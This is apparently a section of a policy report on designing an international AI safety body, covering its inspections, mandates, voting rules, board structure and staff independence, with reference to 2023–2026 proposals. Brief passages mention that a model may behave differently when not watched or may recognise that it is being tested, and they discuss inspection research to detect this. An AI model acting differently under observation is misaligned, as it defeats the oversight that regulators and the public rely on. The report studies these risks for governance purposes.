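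Imperfect inspections can also deter lying. If each quarterly check had an independent 20% chance of exposing a false statement, a company that repeated it for two years would face an 83% chance of exposure. But if inspectors used the same method every time, they might miss the same lie on all eight visits, so they should vary the records they request and the people they interview.

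## Choosing what the safety body does

Those inspectors would work for the safety body, and the parties to the charter still have to decide what else it should do. Since 2023, governments, companies and academics have proposed five jobs for it: assessing the science of AI risk, setting standards, testing models, verifying that developers and states comply, and running a joint research laboratory. People usually argue for each job by pointing to an existing institution, such as the UN's climate panel or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. But those institutions succeeded partly because the problems they worked on had features that AI may not share.

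*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the options. It sorted eight possible functions into four model institutions: a scientific commission, an organisation that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a partnership that gives countries access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. Three of the 11 co-authors worked at Google DeepMind and two had ties to OpenAI, but they raised serious doubts about every option. They proposed no separate institution for testing. The paper came out in July, four months before Britain founded its AI safety institute.

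| Job | Precedent | Who does it for AI now |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | The UN Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report |
| Set standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | The EU within its market; national institutes, for test methods |
| Test models | National AI safety institutes | The same institutes and private evaluators, mostly with developers' permission |
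| Verify compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency | The EU's AI Office within its market; nobody between states |
| Run a joint laboratory | CERN | Nobody |

### What made the precedents work

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does no research. Its authors read what other scientists have published and agree on what the evidence shows. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, which makes the summary hard for their governments to disown later. This process suits climate science, which has an enormous literature and whose main conclusions change slowly. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote one recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers.

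They doubted that a panel on advanced AI could do the same, because it would have had little research to assess in 2023 and members from every region might struggle to agree on anything useful. They thought a less formal group of advisers might keep up with the technology better.

Both kinds of panel now exist. One is the UN's Scientific Panel, and the other is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and which Yoshua Bengio, one of the co-authors, chairs. Both still lack much of the evidence that companies hold, such as test scores for unreleased models. The safety body could therefore help most by giving these panels figures from developers' disclosures, and it has little reason to start a third panel.

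The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the rules that let a plane from one country land safely in another. Countries have a strong reason to follow these rules, because others can close their airspace to airlines from a country that doesn't. Ho and colleagues suggested similar pressure for AI, with states restricting imports from countries that the international body had not certified. This would probably work less well than in aviation, because a plane has to land where a local official can inspect it, while people can use a foreign model over the internet. A government that blocked a popular model would also anger its own citizens.

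Ho and colleagues also worried that international committees would write standards too slowly, and that a model at the frontier one year might be outdated and widely available the next. Smaller groups have since done most of the drafting, as with the EU's code of practice and the standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is preparing. A safety body would probably spend more time reconciling these texts than writing new standards.

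National safety institutes are a much newer precedent. A government can give its testers security clearance, so they can consult the agencies that study pathogens and foreign hackers. It can also negotiate directly with developers on its own territory. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes strengthening the American institute as the federal government's main institution for frontier safety.

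Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor an institute, and an international body could test models on their behalf. But governments are unlikely to share secret knowledge about biological weapons with staff from dozens of countries. National institutes would probably have to run the most sensitive biological tests themselves and send the results to the body.

Ho and colleagues describe verification methods that vary in how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a more intrusive method, reviewers check whether a country has adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, both do this. In the most intrusive, inspectors visit large data centres, much as the IAEA visits nuclear plants. Nuclear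 inspectors have the advantage of looking for scarce material that they can weigh. Agreement also gets harder as checks become more intrusive. States argued for a long time over inspections for chemical weapons and never agreed on any for biological weapons.

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" often overlook the middle of this scale. ICAO, for example, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, qualified inspectors and a record of using both, rather than inspecting every aircraft. The safety body could audit AI regulators in the same way, checking whether they had read the reports they received, how quickly they acted on urgent ones, and whether they had ever fined anyone.

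These audits would suit the charter because it binds states to regulate their developers. They would not require access to a model, so a government could hardly cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse them. But a developer can deceive even a diligent regulator, so the audits could not replace checks on developers.

### The dispute over a "CERN for AI"

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to do physics that none of them could afford alone. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked for a decade to design and build its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, according to the London think tank Chatham House. The members could also share the results easily, because CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its work and keeps it out of military research, and because sharing discoveries such as the Higgs boson took no market away from any country.

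AI research also needs very expensive machines, but private companies own most of them, and the companies' discoveries can be worth billions if kept from rivals. A joint laboratory would have to buy or borrow machines and persuade companies to share their secrets.

People who want a "CERN for AI" often have different projects in mind. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Some backers want a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories, some want an international institute that tests models, some mainly want to secure computing power for Europe, and others want countries to build frontier models together. A government that joined to support safety testing could find that its partners expected the new body to develop AI models.

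Ho and colleagues proposed a laboratory that would do only safety research. It would have its own computing power and engineers, and would get access to models through agreements with their developers. They worried that developers would refuse access, because a visiting researcher might copy a model's weights or learn how to reproduce it. They also feared that the laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies doing the most dangerous work, though joint appointments could reduce that problem.

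Miles Brundage, who was at OpenAI when he co-wrote the 2023 paper, argues in detail for a much bigger project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants companies and countries to pool their work in one civilian project that would eventually become the world's leading AI developer. The partners would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then do safety research together and agree on a plan for going further. They would only then build AI well beyond human ability and distribute smaller versions of it around the world. Security comes first because thieves, including reckless ones, would otherwise steal whatever the project built. Brundage says that today's biggest AI data centres are insecure and the secure ones are small.

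Brundage makes a moral argument that because superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, everyone should share in its benefits and the project should answer to all of humanity. He also argues that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher now each help only one project, which may not be the one with the most capable model. A project far ahead of its rivals could also slow down when safety required it, which companies in a close race find very hard to do.

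Brundage isn't sure this is the right plan and admits that nobody has worked it out in enough detail to satisfy companies and governments. For example, dividing technical secrets among separate teams would limit what a leaker could take, but it might make the project harder for outsiders to trust.

Some safety advocates consider the idea a distraction. They think governments are unlikely to merge the leading companies and would instead fund a new laboratory whose models would be two or three generations behind. In their view, weak enforcement is a bigger problem than a lack of research. They want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, and then create an inspection agency.

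Inspectors with legal authority could already check some claims, such as whether published scores match the tests, without a new laboratory. But nobody yet has reliable methods for checking whether a model behaves the same when nobody is watching, or whether a data centre has hosted a secret training run, and stronger enforcement won't answer those questions. An inspection agency that did no research would probably keep to claims that were easy to check.

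A laboratory working at the frontier could also make AI more capable, even if it aimed only to make AI safer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training models on people's ratings, partly to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT, whose success intensified the commercial race.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges a similar drawback at Anthropic. He writes that a leading company can pull its rivals more strongly towards good safety practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence does not justify the acceleration if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate.

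A public laboratory that built frontier models would have the same problem. Brundage's answer depends on the laboratory having a large lead, but it would start far behind the leading American companies. Unless those companies joined, it would be one more competitor until it caught up.

Much safety research doesn't require building a new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop many tests just by querying a model. Researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, but it doesn't necessarily have to be the latest version.

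The safety body could therefore do useful research without training a frontier model. It would still need access to unreleased models to examine them for dangers that older ones don't show. Chatham House warned that a laboratory without such access would depend on what companies chose to share and might lose good researchers to those companies. The charter's right of access would do more to solve these problems than a large computing budget.

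### What companies and academics proposed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States, with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. It would include the two countries with the most frontier developers, but the reported outline gives neither a way to check the other.

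Writing in the Financial Times in early July, Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum. It would set standards and analyse capabilities and risks impartially, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries and companies that joined and followed the rules would get access to the technology. Altman cited the IAEA as a model, but SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question. In 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues called for an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits.

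Two weeks later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), described American rules as the groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. Other countries might welcome common rules but would have little say over them if American legislators had already written the core.

Anthropic has asked for stronger international controls but has been vaguer about the institution. Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026) reports that the September Call for Control echoed the company's proposal for a global AI body. In June, Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, with several companies and countries stopping together under rules everyone could verify. Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*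 (2026) reports that Anthropic considered this harder to police than nuclear arms control, because AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The company planned to ask governments, scientists, advocacy groups and competitors how such a system could work.

Anthropic was much more specific about American law. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it proposed mandatory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. This plan would give the real power to a national regulator, and the international mechanism would still need to be designed.

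In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, evaluators would work inside each frontier company and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with legal help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

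The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that the last step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The article objects to the limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei compares this limit to the American-Soviet arms talks of the 1970s, but those talks limited missiles, which satellites could count, and nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. The 1963 test ban treaty may be a better guide. Its drafters banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not reliably detect them from a distance.

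In his November essay, Amodei outlined American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, but otherwise wrote little about international coordination. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) objects that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead over China. If Lifland is right, even an excellent American regulator would need the support of an international agreement.

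Some critics object to Amodei's role more than to his proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to regulate and is preparing to sell shares. He questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Mowshowitz supports independent audits but doubts that they would have any enforcement power. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping another "for real". A public inspector could ask which document the staff followed.

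Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who both worked on the UN's AI advisory body, criticised Altman for leaving out the UN in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that companies would help but not own. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing, incident reporting and monitoring, help governments build up their regulators, and provide a trusted forum for information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. It could start from the existing network of national institutes.

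Chesterman and Hall's agency would serve many more countries than Altman's forum and offer poorer governments practical help. But they don't give it inspectors or a right to see developers' models. They complain that leading companies resist outside scrutiny, yet a trusted forum would still depend on those companies to report their own problems.

In the table below, a dash means that the published outline does not include the job.

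| Proposal | Science | Standards | Testing | Verification | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Shared information on risks | Safety benchmarks | — | — | — |
| Altman, July | Impartial analysis | Yes | Perhaps, as part of the analysis | — | — |
| Chesterman and Hall, July | Global evidence base | Yes | Common methods | Standards for monitoring | — |
| Amodei, September | — | Agreed by companies in democracies | Evaluators inside companies | The same evaluators; between states where feasible | — |
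| Call for Control, September | Trusted expertise for every region | Yes | Mandatory tests by companies, with independent evaluators | Yes, through a new institution | — |
| Brundage | Joint safety research | — | Attacks on its own defences | — | Yes |

Of these, only the Call for Control asks states to consider an international institution that would make verification possible. Finnish president Alexander Stubb said he would prefer a new body similar to the IAEA within the UN framework, according to *AI* on the Greek news site enikos.gr. But he wanted to leave open whether it would belong to the UN, so that nobody would reject it just for that reason.

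### Which jobs can share one roof

The same body should do both testing and verification, because confirming a published score means repeating the test on the same model, which takes the same staff, equipment and access as the original test.

The scientific assessment should stay with the UN Panel. The safety body's inspectors will sometimes conclude that a powerful country broke the charter, and its government may respond by attacking everything the body publishes. A separate panel would be easier to defend. It could also publish the evidence for its conclusions, while inspectors would have to keep much of theirs confidential.

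A body that sets standards should be careful about certifying that models meet them. Suppose it designs a test for biological risk, certifies ten models, and then discovers that the test misses an important danger. If it tightens the standard, it admits that those ten certificates were unreliable, so its managers have a reason to wait. The International Organization for Standardization avoids this conflict by writing standards and leaving certification to others.

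The charter can avoid most of this conflict by not having certificates. The safety body's specialists would draft changes to the annexes, the parties would adopt them, and inspectors would report what they found without awarding a pass. Inspectors might still favour standards that are easy to check. That bias partly helps, since a limit that nobody can check is of little use, but specialists from outside the body should also be able to propose changes.

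A milder problem arises if the body both advises regulators and audits them. Staff who helped a country set up its regulator may not want to report that it works badly, so different people should do the two jobs.

Combining inspection with research that members hope to profit from is much harder. Inspectors may learn how a company trains its models, and the company would fear that their colleagues in the safety body's laboratory would use those methods to help its competitors. The laboratory might also depend on companies for chips, staff and early access to models. A director who needed a developer's next model for an important project would be tempted to soften a critical report about its last one. If the laboratory trained a model above the charter's threshold, the safety body would have to inspect itself.

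The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The IAEA still both inspects nuclear plants and helps countries use nuclear technology, which gives states something in return for accepting inspection. But a hospital can use radioactive material to treat cancer without getting closer to a bomb, while a general-purpose model that helps a medical researcher may also help someone make a weapon. Ho and colleagues raised the same concern about an international partnership that would distribute advanced AI.

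Altman's forum would have its own conflict of interest, because it would depend on companies for the technology it offered members. If the forum suspended one of OpenAI's models because the company had broken the rules, members might lose the product they had joined to get, so they would have a strong reason to prefer a lenient finding.

The safety body could do research on inspection methods itself. Its researchers could look for signs that a model recognises a test, or find ways to account for a data centre's computing time. They would publish the methods and let national institutes use them for free. The charter should bar the body from training frontier models and from using what inspectors learn at one company for anyone else's benefit.

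### Three possible mandates

| Job | Minimal mandate | Middle mandate | Full mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Sends figures to the UN Panel | Also researches inspection methods | Same as middle |
| Standards | Maintains common reporting forms | Also drafts changes to all the annexes | Same as middle |
| Testing | Collects results from national institutes | Tests models itself, with access under the charter | Same as middle |
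| Verification | Compares reports from developers, victims and researchers | Also inspects developers and audits national regulators | Also inspects states' data centres and declared training runs |
| Joint laboratory | None | None | A legally separate safety laboratory |

Under all three mandates, the body would receive incident reports and pass on urgent warnings, but it would have no power to license models or stop a training run. National regulators can have that power, as Anthropic proposes for the United States.

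Suppose a developer tests whether its new model helps novices carry out the simulated steps of a biological attack. The developer reports that 6 of 50 novices succeeded with the model and 5 of 50 without it, so the model seems to have made almost no difference.

A body with the minimal mandate could compare this with other developers' reports. It might notice that a rival's model, with similar general abilities, helped 18 of 50 novices succeed, and that the first developer had left its safeguards on during the test. It could ask the home regulator to investigate, but if the regulator did nothing, the body could only publish its doubts. If the first developer had also lied about the safeguards, the comparison would have looked much less suspicious.

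Under the middle mandate, the body's inspectors could examine the original records and have the test repeated without safeguards. A national institute might run the most sensitive parts. If 17 of 50 novices now succeeded, all the parties' regulators would learn of it, and the home regulator would have to decide whether the developer had filed a false report. The body could also audit a regulator that ignored the finding. But it still could not tell whether a military laboratory had an undeclared model with the same ability.

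The full mandate would address that gap, though imperfectly. Inspectors could check declared data centres for unexplained computing time, and the separate laboratory could work on faster and more reliable tests. Governments would find this mandate the hardest to accept, and many methods for checking states still need research. If the body started these inspections too early, it might reassure governments that a rival had no secret project when it couldn't know that.

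The skeleton charter already requires at least the middle mandate, because Article 6 gives inspectors access to check disclosures. It also requires any power over a state to be set out in the treaty text, so adding inspections of state data centres later would probably require a new round of ratifications. Drafters who want the full mandate should therefore include those inspections from the start but delay their use until the methods have passed a trial. In the trial, one team could try to hide a training run in a data centre while another tried to find it.

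## Governing the body: members, votes and independence

Suppose inspectors find enough unexplained chip-hours in an American or Chinese data centre for a large hidden training run. In most international organisations, member governments would decide whether the inspectors can return, what to tell the other parties and whether to publish the finding, and the government under suspicion may well have a vote. The rules for membership, voting and staff determine whether that government can suppress the finding.

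### Every country or a capable few

At WAICO's launch in Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He didn't want a handful of countries or companies to govern a technology that will affect everyone. The case for broad membership is practical as well as moral. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, describes WAICO as a bet on developing countries that can't afford the best American models and are wary of rules from institutions they didn't build. A safety body that excluded those countries would help China win their support.

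A small group could agree sooner, and most frontier developers are in just two countries. The 2022 review of treaties suggested that very small groups do better. Many governments have no AI specialists to send, and each extra member is another possible source of leaks.

The value of speed depends on the decision. An urgent warning about an attack shouldn't wait for a vote, however many members there are. Having many states involved does the most harm while they are still negotiating the treaty, so a small group could write the charter and open it to every state on equal terms. Membership could then grow as it did for the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries signed in September 1987 and all UN members later joined. Latecomers would still have to accept a text that others wrote, which is close to Guterres's complaint. They should at least be able to stand for the board as soon as they join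 and reopen the annexes at a review conference after three years.

Drafters also have to decide how to admit new members. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires a unanimous vote, which in a safety body would let one government keep out a rival. The charter could instead admit any state that has passed the implementing law. That rule would still leave a dispute over Taiwan, which China would refuse to treat as a state. A body that tracks chips needs Taiwan's cooperation because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. The World Trade Organization (WTO) avoided the same dispute in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a customs territory.

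### Inside or outside the UN

The UN General Assembly could create the body quickly by resolution, as it did the Scientific Panel, but a resolution can't oblige a state to admit inspectors. The Assembly can also outvote the United States, the country whose cooperation matters most. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 panel members whom Guterres had recommended, after the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Newsday reported that the vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no. The panel can write its reports without American approval, but a body that inspects data centres in the United States would need it.

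The International Atomic Energy Agency is partly inside the UN system. It has its own treaty, members and budget, but it reports to the General Assembly every year and must notify the Security Council of questions that are the Council's responsibility. This arrangement would suit the safety body, but the charter's penalties should not depend on the Security Council, because the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. CERN is outside the UN and only cooperates with UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. A safety body could work that way too, though it would probably find it harder to persuade poorer countries that it served them.

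### The nuclear agency's board

The IAEA's statute combines an assembly of all members with a smaller board that runs the agency. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. The assembly elects another 22 countries for two-year terms. Regional quotas cover 20 of these seats, including five for Latin America and four for Africa, and the other two go to wider groups of regions. An elected country can't immediately stand again for the same kind of seat. In practice the board has 35 members, 13 of them designated.

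Every board member has one vote. The board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, but the budget requires a two-thirds majority. The assembly of all members, where each state also has one vote, approves the budget, new members and the board's choice of director.

The leading nuclear states always have a seat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but none has a veto. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. If the board had required consensus, any one of the three opponents could have blocked the decision.

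The phrase "most advanced" is the weak point, because the outgoing board decides what it means. In 1977 the board made a political decision to give South Africa's designated seat to Egypt, although South Africa had the more developed nuclear industry, because other members would no longer accept the apartheid government. A safety body could avoid some of this political discretion by designating the countries whose developers had registered the most covered models in the past two years. Governments might then encourage companies to register trivial variants, so models with the same base should count as one.

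A board of 15 would be big enough for a charter with 30 parties. The five states under the closest inspection could hold designated seats, and regional elections could fill the other ten. Those five states would then have a third of the seats, which is a good reason to bar each of them from voting on its own case.

### CERN's council

CERN is governed by a council of all its member states, with no smaller board. Each state sends up to two delegates but has one vote. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, one delegate represents the government and the other represents national scientific interests, so a scientist is present when government delegates discuss money.

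Most decisions require a simple majority of the states voting. Starting a new programme, or appointing or dismissing a director-general, requires two thirds of all members, so an absence counts as a no vote. States generally vote only on programmes they take part in. A state also loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current year and the previous one combined, unless two thirds of members agree that it fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

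A safety body could copy CERN's scientific delegate and its rule on arrears, but it should not copy the clause that lets a member withhold any information it thinks would harm its security if released. That clause does CERN little harm, because its members do no military work together and publish their results. In a transparency charter, it would let a government exempt any model it chose.

A council of all members also becomes clumsy as membership grows. CERN began with 12 European states and can plan its machines over decades, but the safety body may have to decide about an inspection within days.

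### What WAICO's agreement provides

WAICO's founding agreement is public, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes its main articles. Any state may join with the approval of the Council, the decision-making body. Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough, provided that two thirds of all members attend. A member can leave on a year's notice.

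If the 29 original signatories were the members, 20 would make a quorum, and 14 votes could pass a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras gives 13, but two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 14 are needed.) The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. With only three members, two would make a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but that may be a mix-up with a Russian decree accepting the agreement, which took effect that day.

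A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. Magliveras mentions no rule on who appoints the Secretariat's head, how long that person serves or whether governments may give the staff instructions. After the signing, SESEC, a European standards project in China, reported in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO was still settling its leadership. SESEC lists 37 members, including eight that joined after the ceremony. Kenya and South Africa are on the list and, like Kazakhstan, have backed both WAICO and the Call for Control.

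WAICO's signed agreement gives votes only to member states, although a July 2025 commentary on the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) had praised the organisation's planned "corporate voting rights". Companies may give money if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort the organisation's work.

These rules are adequate for training courses and joint research, but a safety body's staff would need much more protection, because its reports could embarrass the member with the most influence over it.

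### Thirty members and five voting rules

In a hypothetical charter with 30 member states and weighted voting, the two largest AI powers might have 20 votes each, eight middle powers five each and the other 20 states two each. Each group would then have 40 of the 120 votes, and a decision would need 80.

| Rule | Needed to pass | Fewest states that can block | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | 1 | Any state that prefers no action, including one under investigation |
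| Two thirds of all members | 20 states | 11 | Middle-sized blocs; absence helps the opponents |
| Two thirds of those voting, if 24 vote | 16 states | 9 | Governments that can afford to attend every meeting |
| Simple majority, if all vote | 16 states | 15 | The many small states |
| Weighted two thirds | 80 of 120 votes | 3 | The two largest powers, with any one ally |

Weighted voting looks fairly balanced here because no group can block a decision alone, although the two large powers and the eight middle ones could together pass a rule that all 20 small states opposed. With one more vote each, the two large powers could together block any decision. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States can block some major decisions alone, because they need 85% of the votes and it has about a sixth.

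Governments like consensus because nobody can force a rule on them. According to Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, the countries that founded the WTO expected members to block an agreement only if a vital national interest was at stake. A few members have nevertheless kept an agreement on investment out of the WTO's rulebook, even though the organisation's treaty allows a vote when consensus fails. The United States alone blocked new judges for the WTO's appeals court until, in December 2019, the court could no longer hear cases. If an AI safety body needed consensus to appoint inspectors, a single member could likewise leave it unable to carry out inspections.

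Treaties generally give each state one vote, with the main exceptions for regional organisations, according to *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024). If ten of the charter's 30 parties belonged to the European Union and voted together, they would need only one ally to block a two-thirds decision. If the EU could also cast votes for members that hadn't sent anyone, it would gain an advantage over African states that stayed away because of travel costs. Some treaties require a state's representative to be present for its vote to be cast, and the charter should too.

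The example also shows a flaw in the skeleton charter's rule for annexes, which lets objections from a third of the parties stop a change. With 30 parties, a vote of 20 to 10 adopts a change, but the ten parties that voted against it can then cancel it by objecting. Article 9 should therefore require objections from "more than a third" of the parties.

The body needs different voting rules for different decisions. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a useful precedent for inspections that one member demands in another's territory. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither country involved may take part in that vote. This puts the burden on those who want to stop the inspectors. No state has ever asked for such an inspection, however, so nobody knows whether the rule would work in a real confrontation.

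| Decision | Who makes it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning | Director | No vote |
| Inspection to check a disclosure | Director | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the board stop it within 24 hours |
| Publication of findings | Director | No vote; a reviewer settles disputed redactions |
| Appointment of the director | Board, then all parties | Two thirds of each |
| Change to an annex | All parties | Two thirds, then six months for objections |
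| Suspension of a state's rights | Compliance committee | Two thirds, without the state concerned |

These rules would give the director considerable power over information but no say in whether a company builds or releases a model. A reckless director could still damage a company by publishing a false accusation. The company should therefore be able to take the body to an independent tribunal, which could order a correction as prominent as the original finding.

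### Protecting the director and staff

National testing bodies are fragile when they depend on whoever is in office. The US Commerce Department created the American AI Safety Institute in 2023 without a law setting out its purpose. The next administration could therefore rename it twice and widen its job without asking Congress. If an international body relied on the institute for biological tests, the institute's priorities could change suddenly.

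Supporters of government institutes can reply that the American institute survived a change of president and kept testing models, and that government testers can see classified information. Its weak legal basis seems to have been a bigger problem than its location. A treaty is harder to change. Amending the nuclear agency's statute, for instance, takes a two-thirds vote and then acceptance by two thirds of the members. The safety body should also have at least two national institutes able to run each essential test.

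A treaty does not fully protect the people who work under it. In April 2002, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, partway through a term. The United States had led the campaign against him, alleging mismanagement. Bustani said he was removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which could have led to inspections there while Washington was preparing for war. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back.

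The safety body's director could serve a single seven-year term, which would make this kind of pressure less effective. The nuclear agency's director serves four years and can be reappointed, so one who wants another term has a reason not to annoy the board. The United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, who had disputed American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme, before giving way in 2005. The safety body's board could remove the director only after the tribunal had found misconduct or incapacity. The drawback is that members might have to keep an honest but ineffective director for years.

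**The body's power to publish without members' approval** is probably the most valuable protection. The developer and its home government would have 14 days to correct factual errors in a draft and mark secrets. If they disagreed with a conclusion, the body would print their reply beside it. They would also use the two weeks to lobby. To discourage this, the body could publish a yearly count of the conclusions that became milder or harsher after the developer saw them. If nearly all became milder, readers would have reason to suspect that lobbying had influenced them.

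**Limits on later employment** are harder to set. An inspector who hopes for a job at OpenAI may go easy on it, but only a few companies build frontier models, and banning inspectors from working at any of them would put off many of the best candidates. The charter could bar inspectors from joining any developer they had inspected for two years after they leave the body, which would pay their salary for that time if they couldn't find other suitable work. The director, who handles every company's case, should stay out of the industry for five years.

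Conflict-of-interest rules have to cover shares, because someone who leaves a frontier developer to join the body may own millions of dollars' worth. Shares in a private company can be difficult to sell, and anyone who can't sell theirs should not work on that company or its close competitors, since a bad report about a competitor could raise the shares' value. The same rules should apply to board delegates and outside advisers, who could otherwise influence the body's work despite having the same conflicts.

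The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute forbids its director and staff to take instructions from outside and commits members not to influence them. CERN's convention has almost the same wording. The rule is worth copying, but on its own it does little to protect staff when a government threatens to withhold its contribution.

### Companies, scientists and the public

The International Labour Organization has the best-established system for giving votes to people outside government. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and all four vote individually. This works because every member country has many employers and workers. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and giving them votes would let them help govern the body that inspects them. They should be able to comment on draft annexes, with the comments published, and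 to respond to findings about themselves, neither of which requires a vote.

Scientists should have more influence over methods. The chair of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee attends council meetings, according to CERN's *Council rules of procedure*. The safety body could give the chair of a committee of independent researchers a similar place. If the board rejected the committee's advice on a test or threshold, it would have to explain why in public. Members of the public could file evidence about an undisclosed incident and receive an answer within 60 days. Consumer groups, trade unions and human rights organisations could attend board meetings as observers, except when the board was discussing confidential material.

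None of this would stop companies from slowly capturing the body. Inspectors would still learn much of what they know from developers' engineers, and the largest companies could send lawyers and scientists to comment on every draft. The body can limit this influence by publishing records of all its meetings with developers and by paying specialists from universities and smaller countries to review the same drafts.

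### One dominant member

A single country can also capture a body. Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that China alone devised and has so far carried out. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 calls it emblematic of China's ambition to embed its own institutions in AI governance. Even if WAICO never adopted a binding rule, training, technical standards and regular contact between officials could lead members to treat Chinese practice as normal.

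Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank CEIAS, thinks WAICO so far seems mostly to group together projects that China was already running with individual countries. It may do more to win support for China at the UN and help Chinese models spread than to write rules. She adds that it could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of those models.

An organisation under American leadership would face the same suspicion in Beijing and many other capitals. To spread control, drafters could put the headquarters in a country with no frontier developer and require the director to come from a state without a designated board seat. No more than a fifth of the senior posts should go to people of any one nationality. These limits will sometimes exclude the best candidate, because many people with the right experience are American or Chinese. The body could partly compensate by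 training specialists from other countries at the national institutes.

### Keeping secrets among rivals

Inspectors would know how Chinese and American companies train their best models, and each government would want to see the files on the other's companies. In the 1990s, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq relied heavily on experts lent by governments. American intelligence used the inspection system to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and when this came out in 1999, it badly damaged the inspectors' claim to be neutral. The UN commission that replaced them employed its own inspectors. The safety body should do the same, and should not use staff on loan from governments or developers for confidential work.

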